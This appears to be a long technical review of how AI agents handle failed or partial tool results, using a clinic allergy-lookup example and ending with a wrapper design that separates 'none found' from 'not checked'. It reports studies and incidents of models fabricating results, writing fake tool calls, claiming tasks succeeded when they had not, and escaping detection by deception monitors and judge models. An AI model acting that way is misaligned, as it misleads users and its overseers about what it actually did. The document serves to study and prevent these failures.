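The newest figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its "Broken Search Tool" test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the final answer fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. The rate was 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort and 77.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instead gave Astra simulated time limits, from four minutes to a year, the rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

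These results come from a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 10 times Astra's on the original version, but in the new results it is almost 49 times Astra's. The percentages are a better guide than these ratios, because a few extra failures can change a ratio greatly when one of the rates is close to zero. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage this sort of deception, so users of those products may have seen lower rates.

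The high rates for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol look hard to reconcile with Sethi and colleagues' 0.0% for declared errors. The most likely reason is that the tests ask different types of question. A model without a search tool can often answer a question about the wider world from memory, and OpenAI's newer test counts even a correct answer as a failure if it doesn't mention the missing search. The balance of an invented account isn't in any model's training data. The clinic's records are more like the invented account, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to them. Looking up drug interactions, which a model may partly remember, is closer to OpenAI's test.

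OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a similar test in which every browsing call returns an error. It also reports that in a test with missing images, GPT-5.2 invented answers more often than earlier models did, partly because some prompts imposed a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows that instruction can't say that it couldn't see the image. A clinic would create the same problem by asking its assistant to fill in "Allergies: yes/no" on a form, even if the error reached the model intact.

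The same card has one of the few figures from real use. In samples of conversations from before GPT-5.2's release, a monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged 1.6% as deceptive. That total includes misreported tool results, invented citations, overconfidence and other categories, and OpenAI doesn't say what share involved tool results. The monitor therefore flagged misreported tool results in at most 1.6% of the conversations, though it can miss cases. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI estimated that its monitor found 84% of deceptive conversations.

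*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for requests that need a tool the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake reply, as if a command or database query had run. Someone reading only the conversation could mistake this for a real tool returning bad data, but the harness's log would contain no such call.

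In all of these developers' tests, the tool is missing or visibly broken. Astra's 1.6% is good news for a clinic whose wrapper passes errors on, but it doesn't measure what Astra would report to the nurse if the wrapper returned `[]` and a success code.

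## Why models accept partial results as complete

Suppose the nurse asks what patient 4471 is allergic to, and the assistant's lookup returns only two of the four recorded allergies, with no sign that any are missing. If the assistant presents those two as the full list, it implies that the patient has no others, which is a false absence even though both entries are genuine. A total calculated from half the rows of a table has the same problem, because it is correct only if the missing rows add up to zero.

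Researchers have proposed several reasons why models accept partial results as complete: partial data looks plausible, no error marker accompanies it, models tend to treat tool output as reliable, and training may reward confident answers. All of these could be true at once, and experiments so far have only partly distinguished between them.

### A test with real files and databases

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on a working system with real files, databases, a local web server and a command shell. If an agent tried to read a file without permission, the operating system itself denied access. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and a second route to it in case one tool failed. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted the tasks under nine types of fault, in 2,100 runs overall.

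A separate model compared each final answer with the known one. It labelled the answer correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure (a report that the data was unavailable, or no result at all). Overall, 45.6% of runs ended correctly, 17.3% in a fabrication and 37.1% in an honest failure. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
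|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% for partial data may understate the effect, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example when the reply had only one row to begin with. But the figure could also be too high, because "fabricated" covers any wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault, and the study gives no fabrication rate for its fault-free runs.

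In one run, the agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned half the rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, so the agent missed about a third of the revenue. It had correctly added the rows it received, but it was wrong to say the total covered all rows. Checking its arithmetic against the tool's output would not have revealed the error.

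### Plausible data

Kaynar and colleagues attribute most fabrication to *silent ingestion*, in which an agent accepts damaged data as valid when it first receives it, without retrying or giving a warning, and bases its answer on it. Agents fabricated less often in runs with more retries. For faults that no retry could fix, they fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry and in 7.0% of runs with three or more. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that agents fabricate under pressure, when repeated failures have used up most of their 20 steps, because fabrication would then be more common in runs with more retries.

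These figures probably overstate how well retrying prevents fabrication. They count only retries of calls that visibly failed. Calls that return partial data don't visibly fail, so runs with such calls are mostly counted in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. For permission and login errors alone, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

The evidence for silent ingestion is more direct. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the damaged call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in a fabrication. More repeats would not have helped, because the fault damaged each new reply too. The agent needed to try a different tool, but it had little reason to do so unless it suspected the data.

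To test whether the content of the reply matters, the researchers took 27 of the tasks, kept the fault at the same point, and changed only what the tool returned:

| Reply | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Compared with partial data, the plain denial cut fabrication by 19.2 points and raised correct answers by 18.5, while honest failures hardly changed. Agents that received a denial apparently looked for the data elsewhere and often found it. Partial data therefore seems to both supply a wrong answer and remove the reason to look for the right one. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% and 33%, respectively.

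The empty result did nearly as well as the denial, and the 3.8-point difference could be due to chance. This is only partly reassuring for the clinic, because an agent that has to total a table can't do much with an empty one, whereas an empty list looks like a complete answer to "Does this patient have any allergies?"

### The missing error mark

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) argues that agents respond to the error signal rather than to the content of a reply. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a trading account, a travel-booking system and a car's controls. Each faulty trial contained one fault, which was one of four kinds. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit errors. The fourth kind returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

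Six models ran 1,920 trials, and Kraishan analysed the 1,694 that remained after excluding those in which the planned fault never fired. A judge model read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault. It then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem:

| What the tool returned | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
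| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The three kinds of explicit error gave almost identical rates, from 91.2% to 91.6%, although each calls for a different response. This fits the idea that agents react to the error signal itself.

However, content has some effect, since agents questioned wrong values much more often than correct ones. The 58.8% overstates that effect because agents would have questioned some of those values anyway. If false alarms are equally common whether or not a value is wrong, agents detected about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors.

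The remaining gap isn't necessarily due to inattention, because an agent can detect a wrong value only if something contradicts it. For example, the tank's capacity may be lower than the reported fuel level, or an earlier copy of the list may still have the missing item. But a share price 30% too high may contradict nothing in the conversation. Kraishan doesn't separate the wrong values an agent could have caught from those it couldn't, so it is unclear how much agents would improve by paying closer attention.

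Success rates can hide such mistakes. Kraishan also checked whether each trial left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. The states matched in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. If an agent reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user, the system's state doesn't change, so a test that checks only the state counts the trial as a success.

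Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a similar gap with nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, many with several possible routes to the goal. An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route around a permanent one, or stops when there is no other route. Even with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, recovery was much rarer when the fault was silent:

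| Fault | With an explicit error | With a well-formed wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The average gap is 37.15 percentage points. It is smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents often failed to recover from those even when they saw an error.

A flaw in ToolMaze's harness may have affected these rates. Dip and colleagues, who later used the benchmark, found that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but stored them all in the conversation. The model could then proceed as if the other calls had run. Dip and colleagues fixed the flaw for their own tests, but it is unknown how much it affected the original results.

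In the experiment with three different replies, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was partial and in 19.8% when it was empty. Neither reply had an error mark, so the plausible data in the partial reply must have an effect of its own. The effect of a missing error mark is harder to isolate, because a reply with an error mark usually contains no data to misuse.

### Trust in tools

In an early demonstration of misplaced trust, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator, which had altered a digit, the size or the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, and they were far less accurate than with no calculator at all. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it also wrote out its reasoning.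 The model could evidently do much of the arithmetic, but without the warning it relied on the calculator.

Those models are now old, but some newer ones respond to a warning in the same way. In ToolMaze, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks with a temporary silent fault under the standard prompt, and 43.25% when the prompt warned of tool failures and described ways to recover. This suggests that much of its poor performance came from assuming by default that tools work. The warning made almost no difference to MiniMax-M2.7, which completed 9.50% of these tasks without it and 9.25% with it.

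Kraishan tried a milder instruction with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, telling them to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that checking is harder for an agent in the middle of a task than for a model judging a single result, as in the calculator test. But the agents in ToolMaze were also mid-task, and most did better with a warning. The wording may also matter, since the instruction didn't mention that a tool could be wrong.

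A model may defer to a tool even when it notices a problem. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a test of 14 models with corrupted results from web search, a code executor and a second language model. The agents adopted the corrupted web search content in 68.0% of cases. In their written reasoning, they sometimes questioned the result or even gave the correct answer, yet they still passed the corrupted content on to users and rarely mentioned the conflict. Because the agent had detected the problem, these cases are not silent ingestion.

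### Written reasoning

Models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which gives them a chance to question a result. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data it rose from 38% to 52%. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the extra fabrications replaced cases where the agent would have reported failure. Written reasoning made the agents less likely to state a wrong answer, though apparently no more likely to find the right one.

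Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which does extra reasoning before it responds, and a standard model from the same family without that feature. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 points less often than the standard models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. There was no clear difference in how often the two groups recovered.

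The two comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Kaynar and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The same models, with and without written reasoning | Different models from the same family |
| What the study measured | Whether the final answer was false | Whether the agent's next words treated the result as a problem |
| Effect of reasoning | Fewer false answers | Fewer mentions of a problem |

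In Kraishan's comparison, the sibling models could also write about a result before the next call, so both versions worked with some written reasoning. The versions may also differ in their training, which could affect how much information their replies give the user.

The outcome measures differ even more. A reasoning model might identify a problem in its private reasoning and try something else without mentioning the problem in its visible text. Kraishan acknowledges that an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would be counted as not noticing. This way of counting could explain why the reasoning models changed course more often while mentioning fewer problems. Kraishan's interpretation is that extra reasoning helps a model more with thinking of alternatives than with checking a value. The data fit both explanations, and grading the final answers of each pair for accuracy would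 help decide between them.

The evidence on reasoning models is also uneven. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek gap could be due to chance, and three pairs are too few to support a claim about reasoning models in general.

Sun and colleagues had already found that the apparent benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Without a warning about the calculator, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the arithmetic rose from 23% to 46% when it wrote out its reasoning. When it only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 79% to 70%. In that second task, models that reasoned mostly erred by rejecting correct results, often because they had miscopied the problem.

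### More capable models

Limited capability doesn't seem to be the only reason models accept partial results as complete, because the problem shrinks only to some extent as they improve. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, compared with 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but its rate was still 27.2% when the data was partial. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost twice as often as Llama 3.1 70B, yet the two fabricated about equally often, at 19.0% and 18.7%.

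Capability helps more when the agent can see the error. In another test, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of a file they couldn't read. DeepSeek's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek could repair the fault because the operating system had reported the cause.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of model size from six open-weight models. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in completing fault-free tasks, but only 4.88 points in recovering from faults. This is a rough trend because the six models come from four developers and differ in much besides size. The recovery figure also combines declared and silent faults, so it doesn't show how size affects recovery from silent faults alone.

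*When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports on agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger language models did so more completely, even where they could have done better by another method. This tool gave imperfect predictions rather than partial data, so the result may not carry over to truncated replies. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a stronger model will be less likely to accept a tool's output uncritically.

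### Scoring that rewards a guess

Another explanation is how developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

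They propose a penalty for wrong answers, with a confidence threshold *t* that the instructions state openly. A correct answer still earns one point and abstention earns nothing, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

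In the earlier clinic example, where half of the searches for existing entries failed silently, an empty result left an 18.4% chance that an allergy was on file. "No allergies on file" was therefore correct with a probability of 81.6%. Under ordinary scoring, that answer earns 0.816 points on average, while "I could not determine that" earns nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the average falls to 0.816 − 0.184 × 9, or about −0.84, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

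The argument shows that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of any model's behaviour comes from this. Kalai and colleagues didn't test models with failing tools. They address the subject directly only once, saying that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search gives no confident answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings could have a similar effect.

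However, scoring that rewards guessing doesn't easily explain the $32,000 total. It encourages a model to answer when it is unsure, but an agent that never suspects missing rows isn't unsure, so a reward for abstaining would give it no reason to abstain. The incentive to guess better explains cases where the agent has doubts and suppresses them, as in the tests with corrupted web searches.

Rewarding correct guesses may also help explain why models report many declared failures honestly. If a tool times out and returns no data, the model has almost no chance of guessing an exact bank balance, so guessing earns almost no reward. Partial data makes a specific answer seem much more likely to be right.

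OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when broken tools kept it from completing a task, and GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3. This is the best evidence that rewards affect whether models accept partial results as complete. The two models differ in other ways, so the reward may not account for the whole drop in deception.

Some tests of tool use could encourage models to accept incomplete results. Soni's ToolFailBench counts it as a failure when a model calls a tool and ignores the result. That is reasonable in this test, where the tools work. But training a model only on such tasks would reward it for relying on whatever a tool returns. Adding tasks with incomplete results would reward the model for checking whether a result is complete before relying on it.

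## How a false absence spreads through a pipeline

When a model accepts an empty or partial result, other agents may build on its conclusion. Suppose a coordinating agent at the clinic takes the nurse's question and hands the lookup to a *subagent*, which does one part of a task and reports back. After the visit, another agent writes a summary. The assistant then copies facts from the summary into a memory store, which it searches at the start of later conversations. On Tuesday, the lookup for patient 4471 times out and the wrapper returns `[]`.

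| Step | Text passed on | Information dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | `[]` | The error |
| Subagent | "No allergies found in the records service, Tuesday 14:10." | Nothing more |
| Coordinating agent | "Records service, Tuesday 14:10: no allergies." | The uncertainty, as "none found" becomes "none" |
| Visit summary | "No allergies (Tuesday)." | The scope of the search |
| Memory store | "Patient 4471 has no allergies." | The time |
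| New conversation in November | "We have already established that the patient has no allergies." | Any sign that the claim rests on one lookup |

Only the wrapper handled an error. The later steps just shortened the text, as people routinely do with notes. The subagent's sentence still included a database and a time, so a careful reader could have repeated the search, but by November the note gave readers no reason to do so.

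The same shortening can produce an unsupported claim even when the lookup worked. The search completed on Monday supports "no allergies in the records service as of Monday", but not the memory store's entry, "Patient 4471 has no allergies". Repairing the wrapper would therefore prevent only some of the false absences in the memory store.

### Handoffs between agents

There is little research on what happens to a tool error as it passes from agent to agent. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues come closest to measuring this in *Lost in Delegation* (2026). They gave four models sets of factual questions that required web searches, such as the release years of five books. In one set-up, a single agent did all the searching. In two others, an orchestrator without a search tool could pass questions to subagents and received only their final answers. Web pages often refused access with a 403 ("Forbidden")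 error or had no readable content. The table shows how often the agents still got the affected items right.

| Problem with a page | Single agent | Orchestrator must delegate | Orchestrator may delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 error | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| No readable content | 60% | 50% | 45% |

A single agent receives the refusal directly and can look elsewhere, while an orchestrator receives it only if the subagent reports it. But the lost error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Delegation also lowered overall accuracy on recent facts, from 75% to 66% or 64%, and the three set-ups didn't have errors on the same items. Telling subagents to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains. The experiment measured correct answers, not false claims of absence.

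A question can also change when one agent passes it to another. When GPT-5 had to find the release year of a 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, it asked a subagent about the song of that name. The subagent correctly answered 2015. In the clinic, a coordinating agent that needs to find out whether a patient has any allergies might ask only about penicillin, get an accurate "no", and tell the nurse that the patient has no allergies.

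Other work on teams of agents addresses the problem less directly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists failures that include agents ignoring tool results or not sharing them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models how agents amplify or correct one another's errors, but it studies knowledge and reasoning tasks rather than failed tool calls.

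There is better evidence on how expressions of uncertainty get lost. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling the model each time to share the important parts with the next agent. The name of the city survived in every chain and the dates survived in 35%, but hedged phrases had a half-life of one step. At that rate, a caveat would survive four handoffs one time in 16. However, the article contained only two hedges, and the instruction encouraged shortening.

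In their second experiment, they relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain, and all ten drifted towards the same moderate level of confidence. By analogy, "none found, but the search may be incomplete" would become firmer, and "there are definitely no allergies" would become softer. In both cases, the final wording would depend on how the model tends to phrase things and not on whether the search finished.

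*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) also found that repeated paraphrasing weakens words such as "may", even though the overall meaning stays close to the original. An automatic check that compares meaning could therefore approve a summary that had lost its warning. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses "confidence laundering" to describe how an uncertain result is treated as established once it is handed to the next component. In its tests, passing an explicit uncertainty signal along with the result reduced overconfidence in every model.

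Even when the original wording is kept, an agent may not act on it. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a security review must approve a document before anyone sends it outside the company. A later message calls the approval a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks for the document to be sent anyway. An agent could likewise repeat "the pharmacy did not respond" and still write "no allergies" on the form.

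### What memory preserves

A memory store can swallow an error that every earlier step preserved. *AMBER* (2026) introduces a web agent that can only add to its memory and compares it with MemAgent, which rewrites its memory as it goes. In one task, both agents tried the disallowed command `clear()` and recorded the error. MemAgent then overwrote that entry with a note that the field had been cleared. It issued the command eight times in total and needed 24 steps, while the other agent, which kept the error, finished in nine.

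Agents can also store tentative statements in memory as facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. In those memories, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information.

A wrong value tends to stay in memory once it is stored. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment with planted errors in which 80% of the distorted values remained in memory at the end of the dialogue. Of the wrong answers that followed, 97% cited the damaged record. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. If the same holds for the clinic, a stored "no allergies" is most dangerous for patients with little other information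 on file.

Even when contradicting evidence exists, agents may not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, such evidence existed before the failure appeared, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice the evidence and save the run. A language model did the labelling, and no person independently checked a sample of its labels.

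### Twenty sources and one gap

Agents that do research often query many sources and report how many they searched. Suppose an agent queries 20 sources, and each fails unseen 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 searches finish is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance of at least one gap is therefore:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

In about a third of runs, at least one search doesn't finish. Every report still reads "20 sources searched" because that figure is the number of calls the agent made, whether or not the searches finished.

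| Sources queried | Runs with at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 33.2% |
| 50 | 63.6% |

To keep gaps below 1% of runs with 20 sources, each source could fail only about once in 2,000 searches.

A failed source leaves a negative answer unsupported but not necessarily wrong. If a patient's only allergy entry is in one of the 20 sources, the agent misses it when that source fails, which happens 2% of the time. The 33% chance that at least one source fails matters more when the agent presents its list as complete. If each source holds a different entry, a third of those lists will be missing at least one.

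The figure also depends on the failures being independent. If all 20 sources share a network connection that drops out 2% of the time, only 2% of runs have a gap, but those runs lose every source. If no two sources ever fail in the same run, the share of runs with a gap rises to 40%. The average is 0.4 missing sources per run in each case, so a 2% failure rate per source isn't enough to work out how many reports have gaps.

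### Why monitoring shows nothing wrong

Operators commonly watch for exceptions, slow responses and runs that don't finish. A swallowed error may not show up as any of these. The wrapper has already caught the exception. A call with an expired password fails immediately, without slowing the run, and even a ten-second timeout can go unnoticed in a run that takes several minutes. The model then writes a normal closing message, and the harness records a completed run.

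tianpan.co's *Silent Success* points out that many teams also judge success by that closing message. Their dashboard would look the same whether 2% of the "successful" runs hid a server error or none did. The post has no data on how many teams do this, but the argument holds for any measure that reads only what the agent wrote.

Monitoring software can swallow errors too. In the personal-assistant system that Wu operates, an audit counted the checks that failed but left out those that crashed, and reported that all its rules held. Another 67 checks ran no code for months because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong field. The system had 4,286 unit tests, yet people reading its output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. That share is weak evidence about failures in general, because Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed for a time.

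An alert can also omit the cause of a failure. An evening digest in the same system failed two days running with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply included this reason, but one program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next never read the text inside it, and the last kept only the code and its standard phrase. Unlike the clinic's nurse, the operator learned that something had failed, but the alert didn't indicate what to fix.

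### False success

For actions, the counterpart of a false absence is a *false success*, a claim to have completed a task when the system's state shows otherwise. A false success can also lead people to believe wrongly that something doesn't exist. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to record a penicillin allergy, the save fails, and the assistant replies that it has added the entry. The next lookup works and finds no allergies on file. A doctor who reads that result has no reason to doubt it, and the nurse doesn't know that the allergy needs to be entered again.

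*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in two collections of agent runs. The first contains 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which eight models handled simulated customer-service requests. The second contains 1,879 runs from AppWorld, in which agents operated simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and music. Both benchmarks use a program to check the outcome against the required state.

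| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs. False success occurred in 6.2% of all tau2-bench runs. The AppWorld figure covers only two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and leaves out runs that ended without a status report. It comes from old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

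The telecom figure comes from only 15 runs. In that setting, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently of the agent, which may discourage false claims or expose them early. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because only the telecom setting works this way and it differs from the rest in other ways too.

The study doesn't show how many false successes began with a swallowed error. An agent can also claim success after doing the wrong thing, or nothing. In AppWorld, false successes typically came after long series of calls that only read data, which can happen without a tool failure.

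A common safeguard is to have a second model judge each run. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best judge reached 0.640, and seeing the full task specification didn't improve its score. A simple program that weighs words and pairs of words reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

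The judges seem to have taken confident closing language as evidence of success. They rated honest reports of failure as more suspicious than false claims of success, so a company that relied on these judges would mainly catch agents that had already admitted the problem.

The comparison favours the word-based program in some ways. It learned from labelled examples, while the judges had none. Advani also assigned the tau2-bench labels by searching closing messages for phrases such as "has been" and "I cannot", and the program reads the same messages. This overlap probably isn't the main reason for its success, because it did almost as well when trained on the rest of the transcript. But it learned vocabulary specific to one kind of business, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. When it flagged the most suspicious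 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were false. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model might do better, though none of these detectors checks the database.

### Swallowed and ignored errors in documented incidents

A user of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, asked for a Python script that would read a data file and print basic statistics. The attempt to run Python failed with the error `python: command not found`. *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long's blog post about the resulting bug report (issue 60497), says the agent still presented column names and row counts, and described the script as "saved in your workspace". No such file existed. Wu Long writes that the framework had passed the error to the model, so the error was ignored rather than swallowed, and the result was a false success.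 The post is a second-hand account and doesn't reproduce the full text the model received.

Wu's first-hand account describes a system that couldn't write its backups to an external drive for 60 days. During the investigation, Wu ran tools that list open files, access rights and disk snapshots. The operating system denied the tools access, under the same restriction that was blocking the backup, so they returned nothing. The diagnostic program recorded this as "normal/empty". These false absences helped hide the cause while Wu ruled out six other explanations, including a disconnected drive. The tools now save error messages separately and mark a denied request as denied.

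Wang and colleagues found a swallowed error in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs that researchers use to test methods for finding the agent at fault. It includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. A text search showed that 26 of these runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The error is still in the logs, but anyone who scores only the final answers would mistake these 25 for the agents' work. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25 failures, so a method trained on their labels could learn to blame the web-browsing agent for a rejected request.

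## Tool results that separate "none found" from "not checked"

The clinic's wrapper is the last piece of code that still has the timeout on Tuesday, so it is the easiest place to prevent the false absence. To pass on what it knows, it can replace the bare list with a reply that has four possible outcomes:

- `found`: the search finished and returned every matching entry;
- `none_found`: the search finished and nothing matched;
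- `partly_checked`: the search covered only part of its scope;
- `not_checked`: the search did not run, or it returned nothing usable.

Neither of the last two shows that no entry exists, but they call for different next steps. A partial search can continue from where it stopped and may already have found an entry.

### The allergy tool, rewritten

Suppose the records service includes the total number of entries in each reply. The wrapper could then look like this:

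```python
def get_allergies(patient_id):
    result = {
        "outcome": "not_checked",
        "scope": f"drug allergies, clinic records, patient {patient_id}",
        "entries": None, "returned": None, "total": None,
        "cause": None, "retry_may_help": None, "as_of": None}
    try:
        reply = records.query(patient_id)
    except TimeoutError:
        result.update(cause="records service timed out after 10 s",
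                      retry_may_help=True)
        return result

    entries, total = reply["allergies"], reply["total"]
    if len(entries) < total:
        result.update(outcome="partly_checked", retry_may_help=False,
                      cause="service returned only part of the list")
    elif entries:
        result["outcome"] = "found"
    else:
        result["outcome"] = "none_found"
    result.update(entries=entries, returned=len(entries),
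                  total=total, as_of=reply["as_of"])
    return result
```

The outcome starts as `not_checked` and changes only after a reply arrives. If a programmer later adds a branch and forgets to set the outcome, the tool returns `not_checked` rather than reporting that none were found.

The two afternoons now produce different replies:

| Field | Monday: search finished | Tuesday: timeout |
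|---|---|---|
| `outcome` | `none_found` | `not_checked` |
| `scope` | drug allergies, clinic records, patient 4471 | drug allergies, clinic records, patient 4471 |
| `entries` | `[]` | null |
| `returned` and `total` | 0 and 0 | null and null |
| `cause` | null | records service timed out after 10 s |
| `retry_may_help` | null | true |
| `as_of` | 5 October 2026, 14:10 | null |

On Tuesday, `total` is null because the wrapper doesn't know how many entries there are. A zero would again falsely indicate that there are none. The `as_of` time matters most for recent events. In an example from tianpan.co, a support agent tells a customer that the company has no record of an order, because the copy of the database it searched was ninety seconds behind.

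Each outcome permits a different sentence:

| Outcome | What the assistant may tell the nurse |
|---|---|
| `found` | "The clinic's records list two drug allergies, penicillin and ibuprofen." |
| `none_found` | "The clinic's records list no drug allergies as of 14:10 on Monday." |
| `partly_checked`, with entries | "The records list penicillin and ibuprofen, but I received only two of four entries." |
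| `partly_checked`, without entries | "I received none of the four entries on file, so I can't tell you what they are." |
| `not_checked` | "I could not check the allergy record because the records service did not respond." |

tianpan.co also proposes that the reply repeat the query that the service actually ran. This would expose an ignored filter, but only if the service supplies the text. A wrapper that repeats the query it sent would include the filter whether or not the service had applied it.

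Tianpan.co also proposes a flag, `filtered_by_policy`, for results where permissions hide some rows. Even without identifying the rows, the flag could reveal that a patient has psychiatric notes, so the clinic would do better to add "that this login can read" to the scope for every patient.

### Empty lists in health records

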